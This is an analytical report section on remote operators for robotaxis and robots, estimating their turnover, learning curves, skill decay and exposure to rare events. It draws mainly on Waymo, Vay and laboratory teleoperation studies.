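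Operators can also lose their jobs in more ways than most office workers can. Tesla requires a clean driving record throughout employment, and Waymo checks its agents' records periodically, so an offence on a day off could end an operator's job. Motional and Zoox dismiss staff who break their drug and alcohol rules. Tesla immediately removes operators who are drowsy on duty from the work and may dismiss them, and May Mobility dismisses people for repeated mistakes. These written policies are good evidence that dismissals can happen, but not of how many do. Strict hiring may keep the number down, because someone with five years of clean driving is less likely than the average recruit to fail a drug test or stop turning up.

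The job market is perhaps the strongest reason to expect lower turnover now. About 60 per cent of the contact-centre agents who resigned moved to another job in outsourcing, according to Philippine Star, so they depended on other firms' hiring. Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reported that the contact-centre workforce grew by 4 per cent in 2025, to 1.68 million, and that the industry expected 2.8 per cent growth in 2026. The outlook for outsourcing as a whole has since worsened. The industry's main association had planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028 and now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. The lower figure is below the outsourcing industry's 2025 workforce. Agents who see fewer vacancies elsewhere will probably resign less often, even if they dislike their shifts.

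Turnover among operators in the Philippines therefore seems more likely to be somewhat below 45 per cent than above it, but the evidence is indirect enough that 25 or 60 per cent would also be plausible. For the American operators, there is no closely comparable occupation on which to base an estimate.

A departure also wastes more experience in this job than in a call centre, where agents who change employers keep using much the same skills. Of Markey's seven companies, only Waymo had operators abroad, so an agent who leaves its vendor in Manila will probably never advise a car in Phoenix again. In the United States, though, an operator who leaves Waymo could take several years' practice to May Mobility, which asks for remote-operations experience.

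### Layoffs and closures

Operators can also lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their work. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, in December 2024, and Cruise laid off about half its staff two months later. Phantom Auto, whose main business was remote driving, closed in 2024 after failing to raise more money. A closure removes everyone at once, so unlike in ordinary turnover, no experienced colleagues remain to train replacements.

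Better software could cut jobs more gradually. Waymo expects its staffing to follow the fall in requests per mile, but its fleet is growing, so it could hire fewer people and may never need to dismiss anyone. Astro's operators face the same prospect more directly, because they help train the AI systems meant to replace them, according to a summary of the Rest of World report on the technology news site Slashdot. An operator who expects the job to disappear has a reason to look for another one early, and the most capable operators will probably find one first.

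A law could have a similar effect. Markey's planned bill would set standards for where operators work, according to a press release on the website Capitol Releases. If it required them to work in the United States, Waymo's agents in the Philippines would lose their jobs, however long they had intended to stay.

### How turnover and growth together set experience

Even a precise turnover rate would not be enough to work out how experienced a workforce is, because growth also brings in beginners. The Daily Tribune article treats Philippine contact centres' net gain of 60,000 workers in 2025 as the number of people they hired. But at 45 per cent turnover, about 740,000 people would have left their employers that year, so the centres would have needed roughly 800,000 hires to replace them and still grow by 60,000.

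The effect can be calculated under simple assumptions. Let *s* be the yearly rate at which staff leave and *g* the yearly rate at which the workforce grows, with people leaving and joining continuously. With *s* = 0.4, a workforce that averages 100 people has 40 departures in a year, but only about 33 of the 100 who were there at the start have left, because some of the leavers arrived during the year. With *g* = 0.5, the workforce is 65 per cent larger after a year because growth compounds.

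A company with 100 operators, *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5 is hiring at a rate of 90 people a year, 40 to replace leavers and 50 to grow. A year ago it had 61 operators, so it was hiring at about 55 a year, and 67 per cent of the people it hired then are still there. So for each person who joins today, about 0.4 remain from the same day's hiring a year ago.

The same reasoning works for any date. Hiring *u* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*gu*), because the company was smaller, and the fraction of those recruits who remain is e^(−*su*). Multiplied together, the two factors give e^(−(*s*+*g*)*u*). Adding up everyone hired during the last *t* years gives the share of staff whose tenure is less than *t*:

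1 − e^(−(*s*+*g*)*t*)

The table applies this formula to invented values of *s* and *g*. No robot company has published either number for its operators.

| Leaving rate *s* | Growth rate *g* | Under six months | Under one year | Two years or more | Half the staff have less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 18% | 33% | 45% | 21 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 36% | 59% | 17% | 9 months |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 26% | 45% | 30% | 14 months |
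| 0.4 | −0.2 | 10% | 18% | 67% | 42 months |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 43% | 68% | 10% | 7 months |

In the first two rows people leave at the same rate, but growth doubles the share with under six months in the job. Hardly anyone leaves the company in the third row, yet its staff are less experienced than those in the first row, where four times as many people leave but the company is not growing. In the fourth row the workforce shrinks and most who remain are veterans. This could happen if software took over the easy requests and the company hired fewer replacements.

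The last row combines contact-centre turnover with a workforce that doubles every year. Robotaxi fleets have grown that fast. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure that the world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that the American fleet would grow from 1,500 vehicles in 2025 to about 35,000 in 2030, a continuous growth rate of 0.63 per year. Waymo alone had more than 3,000 vehicles by February 2026, so the forecast's starting point was soon out of date.

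The number of operators probably grows more slowly than the number of cars, because each car needs less help as the software improves. For the large robotaxi companies, the last row is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. A company that has just launched with a handful of operators could exceed it for a year or two.

The formula depends only on the sum of *s* and *g*. A company with *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5 has the same spread of tenure as one with *s* = 0.6 and no growth, so outsiders could not work out turnover from average tenure alone. But the first loses 10 experienced or half-trained people a year for every 100 on its staff, while the second loses 60. If the first company stopped growing, its workforce would soon become much more experienced. The second is not growing, so it could not improve this way.

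The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, whether they joined last week or five years ago, so it could be badly wrong. Suppose 45 people leave a company of 100 in a year. They might all be recruits to the same 15 desks, each of which lost three in turn, while the other 85 operators stayed for years. The formula would estimate that only 41 people had been there for two years or more, when the true number could be 85. There is a trace of this pattern in the contact-centre survey, where about 1.9 per cent of the people hired in 2022 did not turn up on their first day. If robot operators also leave mostly in the first weeks, before they have learned much, a company could have high turnover and still keep nearly all of its expertise.

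## How quickly do operators improve with practice?

If operators make most of their improvement in the first few weeks, a company loses little skill even when turnover is high, but if the job takes years to learn, each departure is a large loss. The robotaxi companies have published nothing on how fast their remote assistants improve. The best measurements come from Vay's remote drivers, and smaller experiments compare beginners with experienced people in robot supervision and humanoid control.

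### Vay's trainees in Las Vegas

Hans and Adamy followed 25 trainee remote drivers from August 2023 to December 2024, each for up to 800 km. The trainees drove 14,292 km in total on public streets, always with a safety driver in the car. The researchers counted the times a safety driver took over by steering or pressing a pedal, and used video to find out why. After excluding takeovers caused by other road users or technical faults, they had 183 in which the remote driver had reacted late, wrongly or not at all.

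The rate of these interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km and then flattened. Drivers with 500 to 800 km of experience did not differ significantly from those with 200 to 500 km.

The trainees reached the plateau at 400 km, after roughly 20 hours of driving. They averaged about 19 km/h over the first 200 km and 23 km/h after that. The 20 hours exclude practice on private ground, because the study counted only public roads. Twenty hours is compatible with the driver in the survey by Hardin and colleagues who needed six to eight weeks to feel comfortable. Someone who drives for an hour each working day takes four weeks to reach 20 hours.

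### Which mistakes went away

The counts in this table come from the percentages that Hans and Adamy published, and the distances come from the kilometres driven at each level of experience.

| Reason for the intervention | Total | Drivers with under 200 km | Drivers with 200 to 800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to react to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 49, one every 84 km | 20, one every 508 km |
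| Leaving the lane | 41 | 34, one every 122 km | 7, one every 1,451 km |
| Braking too late for a sign or traffic light | 35 | 27, one every 153 km | 8, one every 1,270 km |
| Traffic light changing to red | 14 | Not given | Not given |
| Other | 24 | Not given | Not given |

Trainees braked late mostly because they had trouble controlling the vehicle. In 25 of the 27 early cases, the trainee saw the stop sign or traffic light and called it out to the safety driver, but then did not brake well enough. In the other two, the trainee was watching other road users and did not react to the sign at all. No driver with more than 200 km of practice made this mistake.

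Lane departures declined faster than any other mistake. They happened mainly at low speed, often in turns and at junctions, and about four in five were to the left. Hans and Adamy suggest that delay, the missing feel of the road and distorted depth on the screens may explain them. People seem to learn to compensate for all three within a few days of driving.

Reacting to other people on the road may take longer to learn. Drivers with 200 to 500 km of experience needed this kind of intervention 15 times, or once every 366 km. Those with 500 to 800 km needed it five times, or once every 933 km. With so few interventions, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that drivers were still improving at this after their steering and braking had levelled off.

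There were only 14 red-light cases, too few at each level of experience to show a clear trend. In ten, the driver made the wrong decision, either trying to get through the junction or braking too hard. Nine happened at more than 19 miles per hour, when the driver had little time to choose.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, graded the same 183 interventions by severity. At least 104 were minor, meaning that other road users would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or that the car would have committed a small offence such as not stopping at a stop sign. Only two carried a significant chance of damaging the car. The learning curve therefore shows that everyday lapses fell, but two serious cases are too few to show whether practice makes crashes less likely.

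The safety drivers' behaviour may also have affected the curve. Hans and Adamy could not establish whether each intervention was necessary. A safety driver who has sat beside a capable trainee for 300 km may wait a second longer before taking over, which would reduce the number of interventions even if the trainee had not improved. But the trainees' average speed rose as interventions fell, so they were not simply becoming more cautious.

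### Drivers who dropped out of the data

All 25 drivers contributed data for the first 200 km, but only 18 did for the next band and 16 for the 500 to 800 km band. The study does not report why the other nine are missing. Some may still have been in training when the data ended, while others may have left or failed. If the weakest drivers dropped out of the data, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything.

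A rough calculation suggests that weaker drivers dropping out cannot explain most of the improvement. The 25 drivers covered 4,133 km in the first band. If the 18 who continued each drove the full 200 km, they account for 3,600 km, which leaves about 530 km for the other seven. The three most common mistakes caused 110 interventions in this band, or one every 38 km, compared with one every 290 km later. If the 18 had matched the later rate from the start, they would have needed about 12 of these interventions. The other seven would have needed the remaining 98, or about one every five kilometres. It is hard to believe that Vay would have let seven people drive on public roads if they needed intervention that often.

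Most of the improvement is probably real, but the plateau was measured only in operators who stayed, so a company that kept every recruit should expect a somewhat higher rate of mistakes after 400 km.

The data also cover only the first 800 km, which takes about 36 hours at the recorded speeds, so the study could not detect improvement over months. In Hans and Adamy's survey of 19 Vay drivers, 17 thought that experience affected how they drove. One with more than 3,000 km said "it's second nature now to know when to start feathering the brakes". Drivers with 1,000 to 1,500 km still described deliberate techniques, such as lining up a marker on the screen with the stop line. Their accounts suggest that braking keeps getting easier long after safety drivers have stopped intervening.

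Vay had an interest in the results because it needs regulators to accept that its drivers become safe. Hans works in the company's operational safety department, which supported the research. The conditions were also easy, with daylight, dry roads and a limit of 35 miles per hour. The trainees drove whole journeys and could see each junction as they approached it, whereas an operator who connects to a robotaxi stopped beside a crash has to work out what happened before they connected. Twenty hours of ordinary driving would include little practice at that.

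### Smoother driving and familiar streets

The companion study, *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, covers 14 drivers and 24,221 km, including journeys with nobody in the car. It measured harsh manoeuvres and distance covered per minute instead of interventions. Drivers got faster during their first 300 km, and their speed levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h from about 400 km.

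That seems to confirm the 400 km plateau, but only weakly, because both studies cover the same company and city over nearly the same dates and so probably share drivers. Speed could also have plateaued because traffic and red lights limit it, however much drivers practice. Harsh braking and steering kept decreasing until about 600 km, then rose slightly between 800 and 1,000 km. With 14 drivers, the rise may be noise. Drivers may also have become bolder, since Hans and Adamy found that experienced drivers accelerated hard more often.

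Up to 200 km, drivers who spent more minutes a day at the controls also covered more distance per minute, with a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. By 500 km, the correlation had fallen to 0.24. Longer days may speed up early learning, but Vay may instead have given more shifts to drivers who were already doing well.

The study's comparison of two ways of preparing drivers for an area shows how easily experience can be mistaken for good training. The group that learned the roads section by section braked better than the group that practised typical scenarios but, as the section on training described, it also had far more remote-driving experience. According to the study's own learning curve, experienced drivers brake more smoothly anyway, so one would expect about the same result if both methods had taught the same things. The difference in average braking force was also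 small, at 2.89 against 3.08 metres per second squared, and acceleration and steering did not differ significantly. The published group sizes are inconsistent too, since the group of six apparently contained six men and two women.

A separate comparison balanced experience better. Ten drivers with no area-specific training and 13 with one of the two kinds each drove about half their distance before reaching 500 km and half after. The trained drivers went 110 km between harsh left turns, compared with 19 km for the others, and accelerated more evenly. Both groups braked with about the same force.

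The two groups drove in very different areas, however. The trained drivers covered about 1,833 km on a network with nine kilometres of streets, so they passed each stretch about 200 times. The untrained group drove about 1,670 km in an area with 1,767 km of streets, which is less than one pass per stretch. The researchers acknowledge that road layout and traffic may have skewed the result. The result seems to be at least as much evidence for the value of knowing the streets as for the value of the training. A remote assistant who takes requests from several cities is closer to the untrained group in knowledge of the streets, even after a good training course.

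### Knowing when to step in

Vay's trainees were always in control, so they never had to decide whether a machine needed help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied that decision at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. They classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. The intermediate group had some robotics knowledge but no experience of the study's simulator, while the experienced group had used it for between one and five years.

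Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels by itself. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or turning back into a tunnel it had already explored. The participant could intervene once, by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment, and the simulation then stopped. The researchers later resumed it to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered after each person's intervention.

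Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while experienced participants gave it time to free itself. Novices also gave worse advice. Most participants placed the point close to the robot, but the experienced ones aimed it away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often aimed it in an unhelpful direction. In the first tunnel, they sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. After novices intervened, the robot covered no more ground than it would have alone, and in some runs it covered less. The experienced group did best, and the intermediates were not far behind.

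In the third tunnel the robot did better without human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already visited over a short unexplored one, and only a few people noticed. Part of an operator's expertise is leaving the robot alone when it is doing fine. At Waymo the car sends the request for help, so agents don't choose when to step in. Serve's and Zoox's staff watch their fleets, so they may have to make that decision more often.

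Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced people at 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 answered, but the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence. If a manager had asked new operators whether they felt ready, the novices, who were the least skilled, would have given the most reassuring answer.

The study had only five experienced participants, so its findings are suggestive at best. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 responses, four from each person, as if they came from 108 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The study compares people who already differed in experience, so it cannot show how long a novice would take to catch up. Novices had little chance to learn during the experiment, because the screen stopped as soon as they placed the point and they never saw the result.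 Remote assistants who move straight on to the next request have similarly little chance to learn from the results.

### Robots with arms and hands

Beginners can quickly learn to move a robot's hands. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2026), 18 people with little robot experience trained for at most 30 minutes, then used a headset and controllers to make a wheeled, two-armed robot fetch medicine bottles, pour blocks from a bottle into a mug and collect laundry. The tasks still took effort. When the experimenter chatted with participants during the laundry task, they found it more demanding and paused more often. An operator who has to talk to a customer while freeing a robot would have the same problem.

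In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators used a humanoid to turn an object over and back again. The time to turn it over fell by about 25 per cent with each block of practice, from a median of 81 seconds in the first block to 39 in the fourth, and had not clearly levelled off by then. Turning it back was easier, and practice made no detectable difference to it.

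Moving the whole robot seems harder to learn. In *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), novices quickly became faster at attaching and detaching a surgical instrument over 20 attempts, but showed no clear improvement at steering the humanoid into position. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of controlling so many joints with handheld controllers. If so, better controls might help more than additional practice.

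People experienced at a task by hand still need practice to do it remotely. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), nine surgeons and trainee surgeons and seven novices moved an eye-surgery instrument both directly and through a robot. The surgeons did not improve by hand, presumably because they had already mastered the instrument. Through the robot, both groups improved steeply and were still improving after four attempts. Similarly, Vay's trainees could all drive but had to learn to do it through a screen.

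Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, compared experienced and new operators. Three people with some experience of teleoperation or immersive headsets and seven with none used a humanoid robot for four tasks, such as recovering a dropped object and pressing a light switch. Each person tried three kinds of camera view, 20 times per task. With the best view, a wide, stabilised one that the team designed, novices took 14 to 53 per cent longer than experienced operators.

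| Task | Experienced, standard headset view | Novice, new wide view | Experienced, new wide view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a dropped object | 23.9 s | 21.3 s | 16.0 s |
| Fetch an object from the side | 9.9 s | 7.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Fetch two objects with two hands | 13.4 s | 10.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Walk to a light switch and press it | 15.7 s | 12.6 s | 9.1 s |

Novices with the new view were faster on every task than experienced people with a standard headset view, so a company could gain more from replacing its headset software than from keeping its operators for another year. Experience mattered most with the worst equipment, an outside camera view of the robot. With that view, no novice completed the light switch task, while the experienced people seem to have completed it in 16 of 60 attempts.

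Most of these studies call operators "experienced" after very little practice. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied the word to students who had recorded at least 50 robot movements. At 40 recordings an hour, the rate in the earlier example of a demonstration shift, a worker would reach 50 in an hour and a quarter. Laboratory results therefore describe the first hours of learning and can't show how someone differs after 11,000 interventions in Manila.

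Feedback may affect how much beginners improve. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports a pilot in which a novice made fewer errors on a task with an automatic assessment after each recording than on a task without one, where progress was slower and often levelled off at a lower standard. The task without feedback was handing over an object, which may have been harder than the other task, picking one up. The finding is still plausible, because beginners often can't tell which of their movements spoiled an attempt.

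### Learning to answer requests

There are no data on how quickly people who advise a vehicle improve with practice. Contact-centre work, which this report also uses as a guide to turnover, is a rough substitute because agents there also have to diagnose problems they did not see begin.

*The role of peers in estimating tenure-performance profiles* used weekly data on newly hired call-centre agents. Their performance, based on how long calls took, rose by 64 per cent in the first year, with the largest gains in the early months. Vay's trainees levelled off much sooner, within days of driving, perhaps because callers' problems vary more than the steering and braking of one car. Remote assistants probably fall in between, since they handle a narrower range of requests than call-centre agents. Their exchanges last only a few seconds, which leaves little time to save, so their improvement would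 show up mostly in fewer wrong answers.

The study also found that new agents learned faster beside experienced colleagues. Their performance rose more steeply during the first three months than that of recruits in inexperienced teams, and they needed 36 per cent less time to match an experienced worker.

This makes rapid growth more harmful than a table of tenure suggests. In the earlier worst-case example, about two-thirds of staff have been there for less than a year. A recruit would have few veterans to ask and would probably learn more slowly, which would leave the next recruits with less skilled colleagues. A company could limit the damage by spreading its veterans across shifts, but Waymo has a reason to group them, since it wants its most senior people on the Event Response Team.

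Software can replace some of this experience. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant to help with their conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

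Motional's cars already send their own plan with each request. This works in a similar way, because a newcomer only has to judge the plan rather than invent one. If the contact-centre result carries over, such tools would shorten the learning period. They could also make experienced operators slightly worse, for instance if those operators approve plans they would otherwise have improved.

### How fast unused skills fade

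An operator can also lose a skill while staying in the job. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people performed after a period without practice. On average, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

An operator who returns to a task after half a year may still work at close to the old pace but make noticeably more mistakes. Companies that measure only handling time would not detect those mistakes.

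Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. If accuracy fades at a steady rate, an agent who had not used a skill since the last session would have lost about 46 per cent of the gain in accuracy by the next one. With refresher training every three months, the loss would be about 23 per cent. The interval matters mainly for skills that agents rarely use, such as moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, rather than those they use every day, such as clearing blocked lanes.

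These averages apply best to remote driving and headset work. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the pooled analysis, counted only skills that involve physical movement, not the ability to recite the steps of a procedure. Advising a car consists mostly of looking and deciding, so that skill could fade at a quite different rate.

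The closest parallel to the rare emergencies that operators face comes from medicine, where some skills last much longer than others. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline between four and six months after training, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that medical students can lose skill at the harder keyhole-surgery tasks after as little as 11 weeks.

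People sometimes keep most of the skill they gain in training. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors a year later, though the second estimate was very uncertain. They kept more accuracy than the pooled average would predict.

*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* tested emergency doctors on procedures for children that they rarely perform. Performance was 15 per cent lower six months after training, held steady for some years, and by four years had fallen to the level of doctors without the training. The study compared separate groups of doctors, so some of the differences may have existed before the training.

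Most of this research was not designed to find the best interval for refresher training. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that 81 per cent of the studies it reviewed tested retention mainly to judge a teaching method, and that few covered fully qualified doctors. Experienced people may keep their skills longer than the novices and recent graduates who make up most samples.

Six months is therefore a reasonable interval for some tasks but too long for others. Waymo could use its interaction logs to start the interval at each agent's last real use of a skill instead of at a fixed date. An agent who had not suggested a path around an obstacle for three months could then practice on replayed cases for half an hour before handling another live one.

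## How many unusual situations does one operator meet?

Operators lose skill at a task within months if they never do it, so the number of unusual situations each operator handles matters as much as the training course. That number depends on how far the fleet drives per operator, how long operators stay and which operators get the difficult requests. No company has published how many interventions each operator handles, but Waymo has published enough about its fleet and staff for a rough estimate.

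### Miles per agent

Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty, according to the earlier estimate from its February 2026 figures of about 70 agents on duty and 4 million miles a week. An agent who works 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) therefore supports about 680,000 miles of driving a year.

If an event happens once per million miles, an agent meets it 0.68 times a year on average. Below, λ (lambda) stands for this yearly rate. For comparison, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars in California had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or six per million miles, counting any contact, however minor.

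Whether an agent has ever met the event also depends on tenure. In the earlier tenure formula, staff leave at a yearly rate *s* and the workforce grows at a yearly rate *g*. Now imagine searching backwards from today through one agent's time in the job. Sooner or later the search reaches either a meeting with the event or the day the company hired the agent. Meetings turn up at a rate of λ a year and hiring days at a rate of *s* + *g*, so the chance of finding a meeting first is:

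λ / (λ + *s* + *g*)

With *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5, the share of agents on duty who would have handled the event is 0.68 divided by 1.58, or 43 per cent. If the event is ten times rarer, λ is 0.068 and the share falls to 7 per cent.

Meeting an event once gives an operator little practice, though. The chance of meeting it again is the same 43 per cent after each meeting, so the share of staff who have met it at least five times is 43 per cent raised to the fifth power, about 1.5 per cent.

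| The event happens once per | Meetings per agent per year (λ) | Share who have ever met it (*g* = 0.5) | Share who have met it five times or more (*g* = 0.5) | Share who have ever met it if staff numbers are steady (*g* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 6.8 | 88% | 54% | 94% |
| 1 million miles | 0.68 | 43% | 1.5% | 63% |
| 10 million miles | 0.068 | 7% | Almost nobody | 15% |

All rows use *s* = 0.4.

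Several assumptions make these figures too high. The calculation treats every event as a request that one person answers, but Waymo's software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. The calculation also counts all 2,000 hours as time at the screen, with no breaks or training. Finally, it assumes that any agent can receive any request, but Waymo sends each one only to an agent certified for that type, so λ is zero for agents without the right certificate.

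Other assumptions could make the figures too high or too low. The values of *s* and *g* are invented, because nobody outside Waymo knows them. The formula holds only if miles per agent have stayed constant throughout everyone's time in the job and newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave. If most people who leave do so in their first weeks, the remaining agents have met more events than the table shows. Waymo keeps about 70 agents on duty day and night, but its cars presumably drive less at 4 a.m. than at 6 p.m., so a permanent night agent would meet fewer events than average. The calculation also requires events to occur one at a time and at random, which is not true of some of the most important ones.

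### A larger fleet

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 vehicles in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported 50 million miles a quarter that same month, or about 3.8 million a week. That is close to February's weekly figure, but 4,000 cars each driving as far as the February cars did would cover 5.3 million miles a week. The quarterly figure may be rounded or may describe an earlier period.

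If about 70 agents are still on duty, λ for the one-in-a-million event is now between 0.65 and 0.9. Waymo has not published a newer count of agents, and if it has hired in proportion to its fleet's growth, λ has not changed.

Waymo's plan for 2027 could make its agents either much less experienced or much more. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 vehicles in 14 months is a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If the number of agents grew just as fast, miles per agent would stay the same, but more of them would be beginners, and the share who had ever met the event would fall from 43 per cent to about 28. If Waymo instead kept the same number of agents, each would support five times as many miles, λ would rise to 3.4, and the share would eventually reach about 89 per cent.

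The pace of hiring may soon matter more than the final number of agents. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), Waymo also wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in about ten weeks. If Waymo's training course lasts 60 days, as Motional's does, any extra agents for those cars would have had to start training almost as soon as the plan became public.

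A small company has a more basic problem because its vehicles drive too few miles to encounter rare events often. Nuro told Markey in March 2026 that its vehicles had driven just over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads since it began testing in 2018. Waymo's cars drive that far in three days. An event that happens once per million miles would have occurred about twice in Nuro's history, so even an operator who had worked every shift could not have practised handling it.

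### How often the cars ask for help

Which of the two futures comes about depends largely on how many requests the cars make per mile, a number that all seven companies withheld from Markey. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to mean much, and that companies measure it too differently for fair comparison. Waymo called the raw number immaterial to its system's performance, since the cars often don't end up needing an agent's advice. The number is still necessary for judging the operators' experience, even if Waymo may be right about the software. Waymo tracks it by city and time of day to plan staffing.

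California collects the closest public data. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for carrying passengers in driverless cars, asked in 2023 what companies should report. San Francisco thought that a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise wanted to report only cars that staff had to retrieve in person. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) set requirements between these two positions.

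Companies must report a "stoppage event" when a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help and stays stopped for at least 30 seconds (for fleet-wide averages) or two minutes (for records of individual stops). Remote advice counts as outside help. The clock starts when the car first stops, even for an ordinary reason, so a car that waits 100 seconds at a red light and then needs 20 seconds of help from an agent can count as a two-minute event.

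Hubbard found that Waymo cars in California made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per thousand miles, or about four per hundred rides. Hubbard does not state which threshold the count uses. The two-minute threshold seems more likely, because anyone can count the individual records, whereas the CPUC's list of fleet-wide figures has averages and percentages but no total of all stops.

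Zoox's filings give a second, rougher rate. The tracking website Platform Aeronaut, which compiles them, lists 935 individual stoppage records for Zoox's driverless cars from April to June 2026 and about 181,000 miles of driving, or 5.2 stops per thousand miles. The rate would be higher if some of those miles had a safety driver on board, which is unclear from the site. The two companies' rates are surprisingly close given how much the companies differ in size. One possible reason is that many of the stops both report come from ordinary city traffic, which a better driving system can do little about.

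If Waymo's California rate holds for its whole fleet and staffing has not changed since February, each agent deals with about 1.7 reportable stops an hour. That is 13 in eight hours and 3,300 in a year, less than a third of the 11,000 interventions that a robot-arm operator in Manila could expect. Agents also answer shorter requests, such as checking a cabin, which the state does not count. However, Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed an agent's help, and that the count can include cars held up by a congested merge or stuck behind another vehicle. The figure of 3,300 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

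At 4.9 stops per thousand miles, an event that happens once per million miles accounts for about one stop in 4,900, which makes it hard to spot. An agent has to distinguish it from thousands of routine stops, such as a car waiting behind a van.

Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, but Hubbard's rate was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, while miles driven grew by 18 per cent. Two quarters are too few to show that Waymo is wrong, and conditions changed during them. Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July after halting it for more than two months, and it was preparing to enter new areas. The number of short requests could also have fallen without affecting the count of long stops.

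In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard treats these miles as a cost, because empty cars need help too. But they also give agents useful experience, since a blocked street looks the same on the screen with or without a passenger, and a poor answer inconveniences fewer people when the car is empty.

### When rare events arrive together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. From about 5 p.m. agents received far more requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

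The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours, though some had causes other than dark junctions, such as congestion. That averages about 23 for each of the 70 desks, on top of shorter requests and those from other cities. An agent on duty that evening could have learned more about dark junctions than colleagues with the day off would in years.

Bursts like this make the earlier percentages too high. Suppose that each agent averages 6.8 requests a year about dark signals. According to the top row of the table, 88 per cent of staff would have handled at least one. But if the requests come in bursts that bring 20 to each agent on shift, an agent is present for a burst only 0.34 times a year on average. The average number of requests per agent is unchanged, but the share of staff who have ever handled one falls to 27 per cent.

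A company has little control over when a blackout happens, but it can make sure that the agents who worked through one teach the others. The best time to do this is the following week, before people forget the details and the experienced agents leave.

### Sending rare cases to a few people

Waymo's Event Response Team handles the collisions, so each member deals with more of them than if all agents shared the work. The company has not published the team's size. If ten of the 70 agents on duty belonged to it, each would support seven times as many miles as before, about 4.8 million a year. Each would then meet a once-per-million-miles event nearly five times a year instead of 0.68 times. At California's rate of six collisions per million miles, each would deal with about 29 a year, which is enough to become good at handling them.

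The gain is greatest for the rarest events. With the same leaving and growth rates, 35 per cent of the team would have met the once-per-ten-million-miles event since joining, compared with 7 per cent in a general pool. If senior people leave less often, say at *s* = 0.1, 44 per cent would have met it. Even then, most of the team would not have met an event that happens to the company about 21 times a year at 4 million miles a week.

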